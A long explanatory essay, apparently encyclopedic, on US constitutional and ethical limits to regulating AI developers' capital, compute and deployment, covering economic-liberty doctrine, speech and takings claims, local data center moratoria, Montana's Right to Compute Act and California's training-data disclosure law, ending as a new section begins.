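# Constitutional and ethical limits on regulating AI developers' capital, compute and deployment

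## Developers' freedoms and the tests for limiting them

AI developers are companies that design, train and sell artificial intelligence systems. Governments regulate them with the tools they use on other industries, such as licences, disclosure duties, safety standards, export controls and bans. The strictest existing and proposed rules target frontier developers, the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models. Developers and their defenders often object that such rules violate rights to property, free speech or fair procedure, or a moral right to economic freedom. Most of the resulting lawsuits are American, and in American courts the objection can be strong or nearly worthless, depending on which right the developer claims.

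Pressure for safety rules grew during 2026. In May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how fast attackers might exploit software flaws. The article adds that the White House was reportedly considering at the time whether to require government clearance before companies release certain frontier models. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

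### Capital, compute and deployment

A frontier developer needs money, computing hardware and users, and regulation can restrict its access to any of them. The freedom to invest capital covers raising money and spending it on staff, research and training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. The freedom to own and use compute covers buying chips and building data centers to house them. The freedom to deploy covers offering a finished model as a hosted service or publishing its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with enough compute can run it.

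One bill can affect more than one of these freedoms. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June 2026. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan, admit licensed auditors every six months, and disclose the risks they had assessed before releasing a new model. Penalties would be as high as $1 million per violation per day.

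The table pairs some typical measures with the protections that developers invoke against them, or may yet invoke.

| Freedom | Measure | Protection invoked |
|---|---|---|
| Investing capital | Licence required before training a large model | Fair procedure; free speech |
| Investing capital | Compulsory insurance against catastrophe | Property |
| Owning and using compute | Local moratorium on data centers | Property, including compensation for a taking |
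| Owning and using compute | Federal limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese developers | Fair procedure; limits on agency power |
| Deploying | Duty to publish training-data summaries or safety plans | Freedom from compelled speech |
| Deploying | Government approval before release | Freedom from prior restraint |

A taking is a seizure of private property, or a regulation severe enough to count as one, for which the government owes compensation. Compelled speech is a legal duty to say or publish something. A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops expression before it occurs.

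The right-hand column omits economic liberty, the freedom to own productive property, invest, make contracts and carry on a business. This is the most natural name for what a developer loses when the state stops a training run. American constitutional law once protected economic liberty vigorously but now barely protects it.

### The rise and fall of liberty of contract

In 1895 New York passed the Bakeshop Act, which limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. The state fined bakery owner Joseph Lochner fifty dollars for breaking the limit (Teaching American History, *Lochner v. New York*). He appealed under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court sided with him five to four, holding that "liberty" includes the freedom of employer and worker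 to agree on hours.

The majority accepted that states have a police power, a general authority to protect health, safety, morals and welfare, and that this power can override a contract. The Court had already upheld an eight-hour day for miners and a compulsory vaccination law. But the majority judged for itself whether New York's limit on bakers' hours served health. It found that baking posed no great danger to anyone, and warned that on New York's reasoning a legislature could also cap the hours of bank clerks in sunless offices.

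*Lochner* would give an AI developer less protection today than it might seem. The majority raised no objection to the statute's rules on drainage, washrooms and factory inspection, and it said that a "material danger to the public health" could justify a limit on hours. An audit rule based on good evidence that a model could help people make bombs might have survived in 1905, though the developer would have had a judge willing to weigh that evidence independently.

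Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in dissent that "The 14th Amendment does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics." He was referring to the English philosopher's principle that people may do as they like so long as they leave others the same freedom. Holmes pointed out that school laws and the Post Office already violated that principle. He argued that judges should not read an economic theory into a constitution, because it serves people who disagree fundamentally. He would have upheld the hours limit because a reasonable person could think it good for bakers' health.

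His view prevailed a generation later, in the Supreme Court's *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish* (1937). Elsie Parrish, a chambermaid, had sued her employer for $216.19, the difference between her pay and Washington State's minimum wage of $14.50 for a 48-hour week. The hotel relied on *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*, which had struck down a minimum wage in the District of Columbia in 1923. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered that "the Constitution does not speak of freedom of contract." It protects liberty, he reasoned, but liberty within a society that needs laws against threats to health, safety and welfare, so a reasonable regulation in the community's interest satisfies due process. The Court overruled *Adkins*, and according to the reference publisher EBSCO, it has not struck down a public policy for violating freedom of contract since.

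The replacement took shape the following year in *United States v. Carolene Products Co* (1938), a case about a federal ban on interstate shipment of "filled milk", skimmed milk with vegetable oil in place of the butterfat. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote for the Supreme Court that judges must presume that facts exist to support an ordinary commercial law. In footnote four, he added that this presumption might be weaker where a law appears to breach a specific prohibition in the Constitution, such as those in the Bill of Rights. He left open whether laws that obstruct the political process or single out minorities should also face closer review. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Carolene Products Footnote Four* treats the note as an early sign of the Court's move from protecting mainly property towards protecting other rights, including speech.

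### How a business rule survives

*Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) shows how little a state now has to prove. An Oklahoma law barred opticians, who grind lenses and fit frames, from putting a customer's old lenses into new frames or copying a broken lens without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist. A trial court found that an optician could measure a lens fragment with ordinary tools and skill, and held that the prescription requirement had no reasonable connection with health.

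The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice William O. Douglas conceded that the law might impose "a needless, wasteful requirement in many cases", but he listed reasons the legislature might have had for it. Some prescriptions contain instructions essential to fitting the glasses, and lawmakers might have thought this happened often enough to justify a rule for every case. Or they might have wanted to push people into eye examinations that could reveal disease. Douglas did not ask whether Oklahoma's legislators had thought any of this. The Court also let the law exempt sellers of ready-made glasses, because a legislature may deal with a problem piece by piece.

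Under rational-basis review, a law stands if it could reasonably serve a legitimate aim, and the challenger must rule out every plausible reason for it. Suppose a frontier developer challenged the six-monthly audits in the Obernolte–Trahan draft purely as a burden on its business. It might show that its models are safe, that most audits find nothing, and that rivals with less revenue are exempt. A judge could accept all three points and still uphold the audits, because Congress might think that a few audits will catch something serious, and it is allowed to start with the largest companies.

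Under *Carolene Products*, a company can still challenge a law by showing that the facts behind it no longer exist, or that its own product differs so much from the rest of a banned class that the reason for the ban does not apply to it. Technical facts about AI change within months, so these arguments could matter more for a computing threshold than they did for milk. They remain hard to win because the judge asks only whether any facts that could reasonably be assumed would support the law.

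Supporters and opponents of economic regulation agree that courts give little protection to economic liberties such as a developer's freedom to innovate. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour restrictions on dangerous models and conclude that American history and tradition contain no right to technological innovation. Developers have an interest in innovating, but the government may limit it on rational grounds. The Institute for Justice's *Williamson v. Lee Optical* criticises the justices for accepting hypothetical justifications for the law and ignoring its benefits to a favoured trade. The institute is a libertarian law firm that wants courts to protect economic liberty again, so its description of how little they protect it now carries some weight.

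### Turning economic claims into other claims

Developers therefore look for a right that triggers a harder test, and speech is the most promising. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) sets out two levels of review above rational basis:

- Intermediate scrutiny requires an important aim and a reasonable fit between the law and that aim. It usually governs restrictions on advertising and rules that apply regardless of what a speaker says, such as a volume limit at a park bandshell. The law need not be the mildest one available.
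- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling aim, such as national security or the protection of children, and a law narrowly tailored to it. If a less restrictive law would do the job, the government must use that instead. This test generally applies when a law regulates speech because of its subject or message, and governments rarely pass it.

The burden of proof also changes. On rational-basis review, the state's lawyer only has to offer a conceivable reason for the law. Under either form of heightened scrutiny, the government must show that the harm is real and that the law will materially reduce it. This is hard to show for AI safety rules, many of which aim to prevent catastrophes that have not happened. A court could therefore uphold an audit duty as a business regulation but strike down the same duty, on the same evidence, as compelled speech.

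How much of AI development counts as speech is unsettled. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, takes a broad view, based partly on the public's right to receive information from any source and partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media companies' control over what they display. He argues that a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training data, sets a model's goals and builds guardrails. If courts agreed, a rule about how to train a model would resemble an order to a newspaper editor more than a limit on investment.

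But under other precedents, the Congressional Research Service notes, a law directed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally without violating the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that it doesn't cover hardware at all. Barthold's argument is most persuasive against rules on what a chatbot may say, and much less so against rules on chips or rules that require a company to guard its weights against theft.

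A speech claim can lead a court to review a law more closely even if the claim fails. Elon Musk's company xAI argued that California's AB 2013 compels speech by requiring developers to publish information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law, but Lawfare reports that he reviewed it more closely than courts have traditionally reviewed disclosure rules for businesses. Anthropic also made a speech claim when it sued the federal government in 2026. Brown (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?* that the case started a debate about free speech for AI systems.

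Property claims have a firmer textual basis than liberty of contract, because the Fifth Amendment expressly requires compensation for takings. However, an owner who wins normally receives money, and the regulation may continue if the government pays. Justia's *Due Process of Law* distinguishes two uses of the due process clause. Substantive due process, on which *Lochner* depended, limits what a state may do, however fairly it acts. Procedural due process, the basis for procedural claims, governs how the state acts and includes notice and a hearing. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, considers substantive due process a minimal obstacle to licensing AI models but procedural due process a real one, since the government would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A developer that wins on procedure gets a fair hearing, but the agency may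 still refuse the licence afterwards.

### Which government may regulate

Some constitutional arguments concern only the division of power between the federal government and the states. Under preemption, a valid federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it or that Congress has chosen to override. The dormant Commerce Clause is a rule that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from discriminating against out-of-state business or burdening interstate trade excessively, even where Congress has passed no law.

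Courts often decide cases on these arguments, but the arguments don't themselves protect any liberty. A developer that defeats a state's audit rule as a burden on interstate commerce can't use that argument against an identical rule from Congress. The milk company in *Carolene Products* argued both that Congress had intruded on powers reserved to the states and that the ban violated its own right not to lose property without due process, and it lost on both.

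A developer freed from California's AI regulation could still need federal permission to release a model. The Trump administration's March 2026 framework, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), said that states should not regulate AI development, though they could keep their general consumer laws and local control over where data centers go. Less than two months later, reports emerged that the White House was considering federal clearance before release.

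Federal efforts to override state AI laws had produced no statute by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the setbacks from July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that burden interstate commerce, which could support a dormant Commerce Clause challenge, but the National Law Review reports that this evaluation stalled. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

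The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making it a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December panel at which the industry's representative, Matt Schruers, asked for a single national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

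### Lawful rules and just rules

A rule can be constitutional and still be wrong. Holmes said that a law could be foolish, or even tyrannical, and still be constitutional. A grim example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which, as Teaching American History notes, he wrote the opinion that allowed a state to sterilise people it considered unfit. The eyeglass rule was lawful too, and if the Institute for Justice is right about whom it served, it wronged opticians and their customers on a smaller scale.

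A just law can also be unconstitutional. In 1923 the Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia. In 1937 five justices changed the doctrine and upheld Elsie Parrish's minimum wage. The moral case for a minimum wage did not depend on that change, so anyone who thinks Parrish deserved hers should think the women in the District deserved theirs.

So a developer's moral claim must be examined separately from its legal one. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's account of property rights, or John Stuart Mill's and Friedrich Hayek's warnings about official power, may give a legislator good reason to vote against an AI rule that any court would uphold. The difference between moral and legal claims can also hurt safety advocates. A law that kept a dangerous training method secret might prevent a disaster and still fail in court, because Mark and Scher expect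 judges to treat compulsory secrecy for AI research as a prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

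## Data center moratoria and Montana's Right to Compute Act

Property law applies more directly to compute than to anything else a developer uses, because somebody owns the land under a data center and the chips inside it. Voters and officials in many places in the United States have recently banned or paused large data centers, while Montana has passed a law that requires its officials to justify almost any restriction on computing.

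### Limits from voters, councils and governors

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026. They took the restrictive side on 40 of them, according to a Ballotpedia count cited by Giella (2026) in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped data centers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before the city approves large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

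Ohio had the most ballot measures, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) gives their terms. Trenton and several other cities banned data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. Urbana set its limit at 7.5 megawatts, and Hubbard banned data centers of any size. Grove City will hold a citywide vote on any development that covers 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

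A 25-megawatt cap still allows a conventional data center but excludes the much larger campuses that AI companies want, such as the 250-megawatt project under construction in Trenton. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that critics doubt whether these thresholds have a clear technical basis. That objection would matter little under rational-basis review, because even a rough limit could help reduce noise, water use or electricity bills.

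Councils and governors have mostly chosen pauses. In July New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, through an executive order that halts projects above 50 megawatts while officials study their effects (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill (Associated Press, *Nation’s first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine’s governor*, 2026). Memphis considered a one-year pause and settled on 135 days (CBS News, *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*).

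### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires both state and federal governments to pay for property they take, including land, goods and some intangible property, such as trade secrets. The Supreme Court has several tests for what counts as a taking, and a builder would normally start with those that guarantee payment if met.

Physical seizure is the clearest case of a taking. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, to support prices. The Court held that the government must pay for goods it seizes just as it must pay for land. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had also committed a physical taking by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. It added that ordinary health and safety inspections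 generally are not takings, so a duty to admit AI auditors to a data center would probably not require payment.

A regulation can also count as a taking if it leaves the owner with nothing of value. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state barred him from building houses on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a state must pay when a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land. The state does not have to pay if the owner never had a right to the prohibited use, for instance because it would have been a nuisance to the neighbours.

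When a regulation leaves land with some value, as most do, courts apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than fifty storeys above it. The Court considered how much money the owner had lost, how far the rule upset the expectations behind its investment, and the character of the government's action. A rule that spreads burdens and benefits across a community looks less like a taking than one that resembles a physical invasion. The owner lost the case, partly because it could go on running the station as before.

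In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court applied these ideas to a temporary building ban. A planning agency had stopped almost all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. The landowners argued that *Lucas* entitled them to payment because they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Court disagreed, because land recovers its value once a moratorium ends, and an owner can't treat 32 months as a separate piece of property. Courts must apply the *Penn Central* factors instead. However, the majority said that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

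### A $200 million site

Suppose a company buys a site for $200 million, intending to build a data center. The county then adopts a one-year moratorium, and the site's market price falls to $150 million. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The county has neither occupied the land nor let anyone else onto it, so *Horne* and *Cedar Point* do not apply. The land keeps three quarters of its value, so *Lucas* does not apply either. Under *Penn Central*, a court would weigh the loss of $50 million, or 25 percent of the land's value. Courts have allowed much larger percentage losses. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld a zoning law that, by the owner's account, cut the value of its land by about three quarters.

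The company's expectations would carry more weight if the zoning code already listed data centers as a permitted use when it bought the site than if it was counting on a rezoning. The character of the rule favours the county if the pause covers every large data center and gives officials time to study the grid, but it favours the company if the council wrote it to stop one project. On these facts the company would probably lose.

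Even if it won, it might not collect $50 million. Courts often measure a temporary taking by the property's rental value for the period, because the owner gets the land back. At a hypothetical rent of 6 percent of the purchase price, the rental value would be $12 million.

If a permanent ban left the site worth only $15 million as farmland, the company would have lost 92.5 percent of its money. It still could not rely on *Lucas*, because the site would have some value left, but its *Penn Central* claim would be far stronger. Even then, it might not win. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Court upheld a ban on a Los Angeles brickmaker's business even though he said he had lost the same proportion. However, the Court had not yet recognised that a regulation could go far enough to be a taking.

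Actual lawsuits have so far focused on other issues. In Hill County, Texas, a company with rights to buy 800 acres said that a one-year moratorium had made those rights worthless. According to National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the company claimed a taking under both *Lucas* and *Penn Central*, but its best argument may have been that Texas counties have no power to pass such a moratorium. The county soon replaced the ban with an approval process, and National Law Review's *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* treats that change as support for the argument about county powers.

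The developer DC BLOX had spent about $23 million on land near the Nashville zoo before the city paused permits. NewsChannel 5's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center* reports that a federal judge dismissed all nine of the company's claims, in part because it had not made clear what property interest it was asserting. He wrote that the company might feel it had received a "raw deal", but that this alone did not give it a federal case. He allowed the company to rewrite three of the claims.

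A claim can also fail because it is brought too early. Goldberg (2026), in *Mich. City Says Data Center Moratorium Suit Is Premature*, reports that a Michigan city told a federal judge the suit against it was premature because a one-year pause is not a final decision on land use. If courts accept that argument, many moratoria will expire before anyone can challenge them as takings.

### Money already spent

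The takings clause protects property rather than spending as such, so a company that has paid architects, lawyers and engineers can't recover those costs merely because a new rule made their work pointless. The spending does help show what the company reasonably expected under *Penn Central*, and it may help establish a vested right under state law. In many states, an owner who holds a valid permit and has spent substantial sums relying on it may finish the project under the old rules.

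Prologis, the developer of the Trenton data center, is relying on that doctrine. The city issued its zoning certificate in December 2025, months before residents began collecting signatures for the ban. WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026) puts the company's investment at $42.3 million. Prologis sued in federal court on November 12, 2026, arguing that the ban cannot lawfully apply to its project.

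The city is the defendant, but it opposed putting the ban on the ballot until the Ohio Supreme Court ordered it to. WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026) reports that residents have asked to join the case because they don't trust the city to defend the ban.

A developer that spends money before it has a permit is in a weaker position. Thor Equities says it spent more than $19 million on a project in Urbana, Ohio, after the city had rezoned the site for data centers and agreed to a tax abatement. According to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026), a city board rejected Thor's site plan shortly after the company applied in February 2026, and the council adopted a moratorium the next month. Thor argues that the rules in force on the day it applied should govern. Giella reports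 that officials in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, accepted that principle in November by approving a data center under the zoning ordinance in force when its builders applied.

State courts have ruled differently on moratoria. *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban* (Beck, 2026) reports that in September a North Carolina judge exempted a developer, which had spent $11 million on its plans, from a county's one-year ban. In Missouri, a judge left Springfield's moratorium in force because the builder had not shown irreparable harm, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026). A month earlier, builders had won an injunction against a moratorium in Benton County, in the same region.

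Arizona protects landowners much more than the federal Constitution does. Under Proposition 207, which voters passed in 2006, a government must pay when a new land-use law lowers the value of a property, with exceptions for rules that protect public health. The company in the invented example might therefore claim its full $50 million, although courts have seldom considered the law.

KJZZ's *Court* (2026) reports that a Texas developer wants more than $54 million from Phoenix because a 2025 ordinance requires special permits for data centers. The judge scheduled a hearing for November 17, when the city would have to prove that the ordinance was necessary to protect health. Other owners had also demanded payment, and the claims initially totaled $750 million, about a tenth of the city's operating budget. The Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown*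 reports that Phoenix let four claimants build instead of paying them. A right to compensation can therefore stop a regulation that a city cannot afford to keep, even if no court strikes it down.

### Chips as property

Under *Horne*, chips have the same protection as land against seizure, so the government would owe a developer the value of any processors it confiscated. Chips have less protection against regulation. In *Lucas*, the Supreme Court warned that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that a new rule may make their property worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale.

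A federal rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also applies to customers from Russia, Iran and other listed countries. American export controls already barred sales of advanced chips to companies based in China, but those companies could rent time on the same chips in data centers outside China.

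The rule still applies to chips after they are sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data center in Malaysia that bought its processors lawfully needs a new licence if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese developer to exceed a threshold. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

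A takings claim against this rule would be weak. The owner keeps the chips and can rent them to anyone outside the listed countries, so the chips retain most of their value unless other customers are scarce. A company also does not normally own the government's permission to trade. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim from a firm that had lost its permits to import assault rifles, because the permits had given it no property right to import them. Foreign data centers would also have to show that the American Constitution protects them.

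A challenger has more promising arguments about agency power and fair notice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, had once advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity. The agency had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but the bill has not passed.

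BIS now maintains that many of these rentals have been illegal since October 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company that the government tried to punish for a rental in 2024 could argue with some force that the agency itself had advised that the business was lawful. If a court found that the agency had exceeded its authority, Congress could later grant that authority.

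Chips also lose value faster than land. *Tahoe-Sierra* assumed that property recovers its value when a moratorium ends, which is reasonable for a building plot. But if a cluster of chips has a useful life of four years (a hypothetical figure), a one-year ban on using it eliminates a quarter of that life. The owner would have a stronger *Penn Central* claim against such a ban than against a pause in construction, though chips, unlike land, can be moved to another state.

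### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act in April 2025. In its findings, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) cites the state constitution's rights to acquire, possess and protect property and to free expression. The legislature says these rights "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computational resources.

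Section 2-10-204 of the state code, the main rule in the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), requires government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This effectively extends strict scrutiny to restrictions on computing.

The definitions make the rule very broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks and any infrastructure that helps to process or store information, so the term covers a data center as well as a laptop. Government actions include laws, ordinances, permits and administrative practices of the state, its counties and its cities. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

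- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes;
- preventing nuisances that data center buildings create.

Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, a city could limit the noise from a data center's cooling fans. It would struggle to defend a moratorium on all large data centers as a noise measure, because a decibel limit would be a less restrictive way to control noise.

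The Act also imposes one safety duty. When a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls a critical infrastructure facility, even in part, the deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework. The duty is light because the policy is required only after the system is in use, and the Act sets no deadline for writing it and no penalty for failing to. The definition also excludes systems that answer questions or generate content in natural language, as long as a policy bans their use for unlawful content. A company could try to use that exclusion for a chatbot-based agent that helps to run a power plant.

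Supporters have sometimes described the Act as stricter than it is. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) says that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review, but the enacted text requires neither. The bill's title suggests that legislators replaced a duty to provide "shutdown capabilities" with the duty to write a policy.

### A cap on training compute

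A hypothetical Montana law would ban training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would start to cover a developer. Its stated purpose would be to prevent models that could help terrorists make biological weapons.

Under ordinary constitutional law, an economic liberty challenge to a cap on training compute would almost certainly fail, because a legislator could reasonably believe that larger training runs produce more dangerous models. A takings claim would probably fail as well, because developers could use the same chips for smaller runs or to serve existing models. They would do better to argue that training is a form of speech, or that the cap unduly burdens interstate commerce.

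Montana's Act would change the case because the cap restricts the use of computational resources, so the Act's test applies on its face. The state might reply that the Act protects only "lawful purposes" and that the cap has made large training runs unlawful. A court should be reluctant to agree, since any ban makes the banned activity unlawful and no ban would then face the test.

Preventing a biological attack would surely count as a compelling interest, although the Act does not list it as an example. The state would then have to show that the cap was necessary. A developer could argue that the state might instead test finished models for dangerous abilities, or require tight security, without limiting the size of the training run. The developer could also argue that efficient training methods can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, while some large runs produce harmless ones.

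| Question about the cap | Ordinary review of a business rule | Montana's Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to justify it? | The developer must rule out every plausible reason for it | The government must demonstrate that it is necessary |
| Does a plausible forecast of harm suffice? | Yes | Probably not without strong evidence |
| Do milder alternatives matter? | No | Yes, an adequate one defeats the cap |
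| Likely result | The cap stands | It falls if an agency or city imposed it, but may stand if a later legislature did |

The Act's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that it is an ordinary statute, and one legislature cannot bind the next. If legislators passed the cap in 2027 and it conflicted with the 2025 Act, courts would normally follow the later and more specific law. Legislators could also state explicitly that the cap applies despite the Act. The Act's findings do not prevent this, because Montana's courts, not its legislature, have the final say on what the state constitution means. A developer could cite the findings when asking the courts to recognise a constitutional right to compute, but they could refuse.

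The Act can't bind Congress either, and its text disclaims any effect on federal statutes. If Congress adopted the same cap nationwide, a developer in Montana would have to obey it. In practice, the Act mostly restrains cities, counties and state agencies.

### Imitators, and whom the right protects

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for states to copy, adopted a model bill based on Montana's in August 2025. Early in 2026, the Mackinac Center found similar bills pending in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina. Ohio's had received four committee hearings and New Hampshire's one, while South Carolina's had just gone to committee.

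Some New Hampshire legislators also proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution. An amendment there needs approval from three fifths of each house and two thirds of the voters. Unlike a statute, it would bind later legislatures, though it would not bind Congress.

Ohio's bill restricts only local governments and state agencies, not the legislature. It might not bind cities, because Ohio's constitution gives them powers that only general state laws can override. In *Canton v. State* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court refused to enforce a statute that stopped cities from excluding manufactured homes, partly because the statute did little more than limit the cities' powers. Trenton could make the same argument to defend its data center ban.

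Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute argues for right-to-compute laws in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). He describes the computer as an amplifier of human thought, like the abacus and the slide rule. He reasons that because people have a right to think, speak and use their property, they have a right to do these things with a computer. He thinks the state should punish acts such as fraud or harassment rather than restrict the tool. Barkley rejects the charge that this would leave regulators unable to act, since they could still do so after showing a compelling need.

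The argument for a right to compute is persuasive for a student running a small model on a laptop. A state that banned this would be interfering with private thought as well as property, and it ought to have an excellent reason. The argument is much less persuasive for a 250-megawatt data center. Unlike a slide rule, a data center that size can raise the neighbours' electricity bills, and owning land has never included a right to build whatever one likes on it. Waiting to punish misuse also makes little sense for irreversible harms, such as an epidemic started with a model's help.

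A common reply is that a right to compute would mainly protect large companies from rules that majorities support. The rules now in dispute limit giant data centers and the largest training runs, and few governments are trying to confiscate laptops, so the companies behind those large projects would gain most. In Ohio, a right to compute would give them legal grounds to challenge bans that passed with as much as 82 percent of the vote.

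This reply is right about who would benefit but does not settle the matter. Rights exist partly to protect unpopular people from majorities, and an unpopular company can suffer injustice, for example if a city approves its building and then forbids it halfway through construction. However, vested rights and the takings clause already address that injustice without requiring a city to prove a compelling need before it rejects the next data center.

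The campaign group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures to put a state constitutional amendment against large data centers before voters, according to WVXU. If it passed, the amendment would override any statutory right to compute. Landowners would then have to rely on the federal Constitution, and courts would judge most of their claims under the *Penn Central* factors.

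## California's training-data and safety disclosure laws

A developer owns information as well as land and chips. Much of a model's quality depends on which data its developer chose and how it prepared them, and a rival that learned this could copy it. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish some of this information. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without payment, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. The outcome of *X.AI v. Bonta* will also affect laws on catastrophic risk, which require developers to publish similar documents.

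### What developers must publish

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces the twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

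- where the data came from, meaning the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- what they contain, meaning the kinds of data points, their number, and any intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- how the developer used them, meaning how they serve the system's purpose, how it cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data;
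- when the developer collected them and when it first used them.

Developers do not have to publish model weights, a system's architecture or the full contents of a dataset, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out. The law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defense. But it covers systems released as far back as January 1, 2022, including every version of Grok. It sets no penalty, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through California's unfair competition law. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the attorney general had issued no guidance on how detailed a dataset summary must be.

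### When a secret is property

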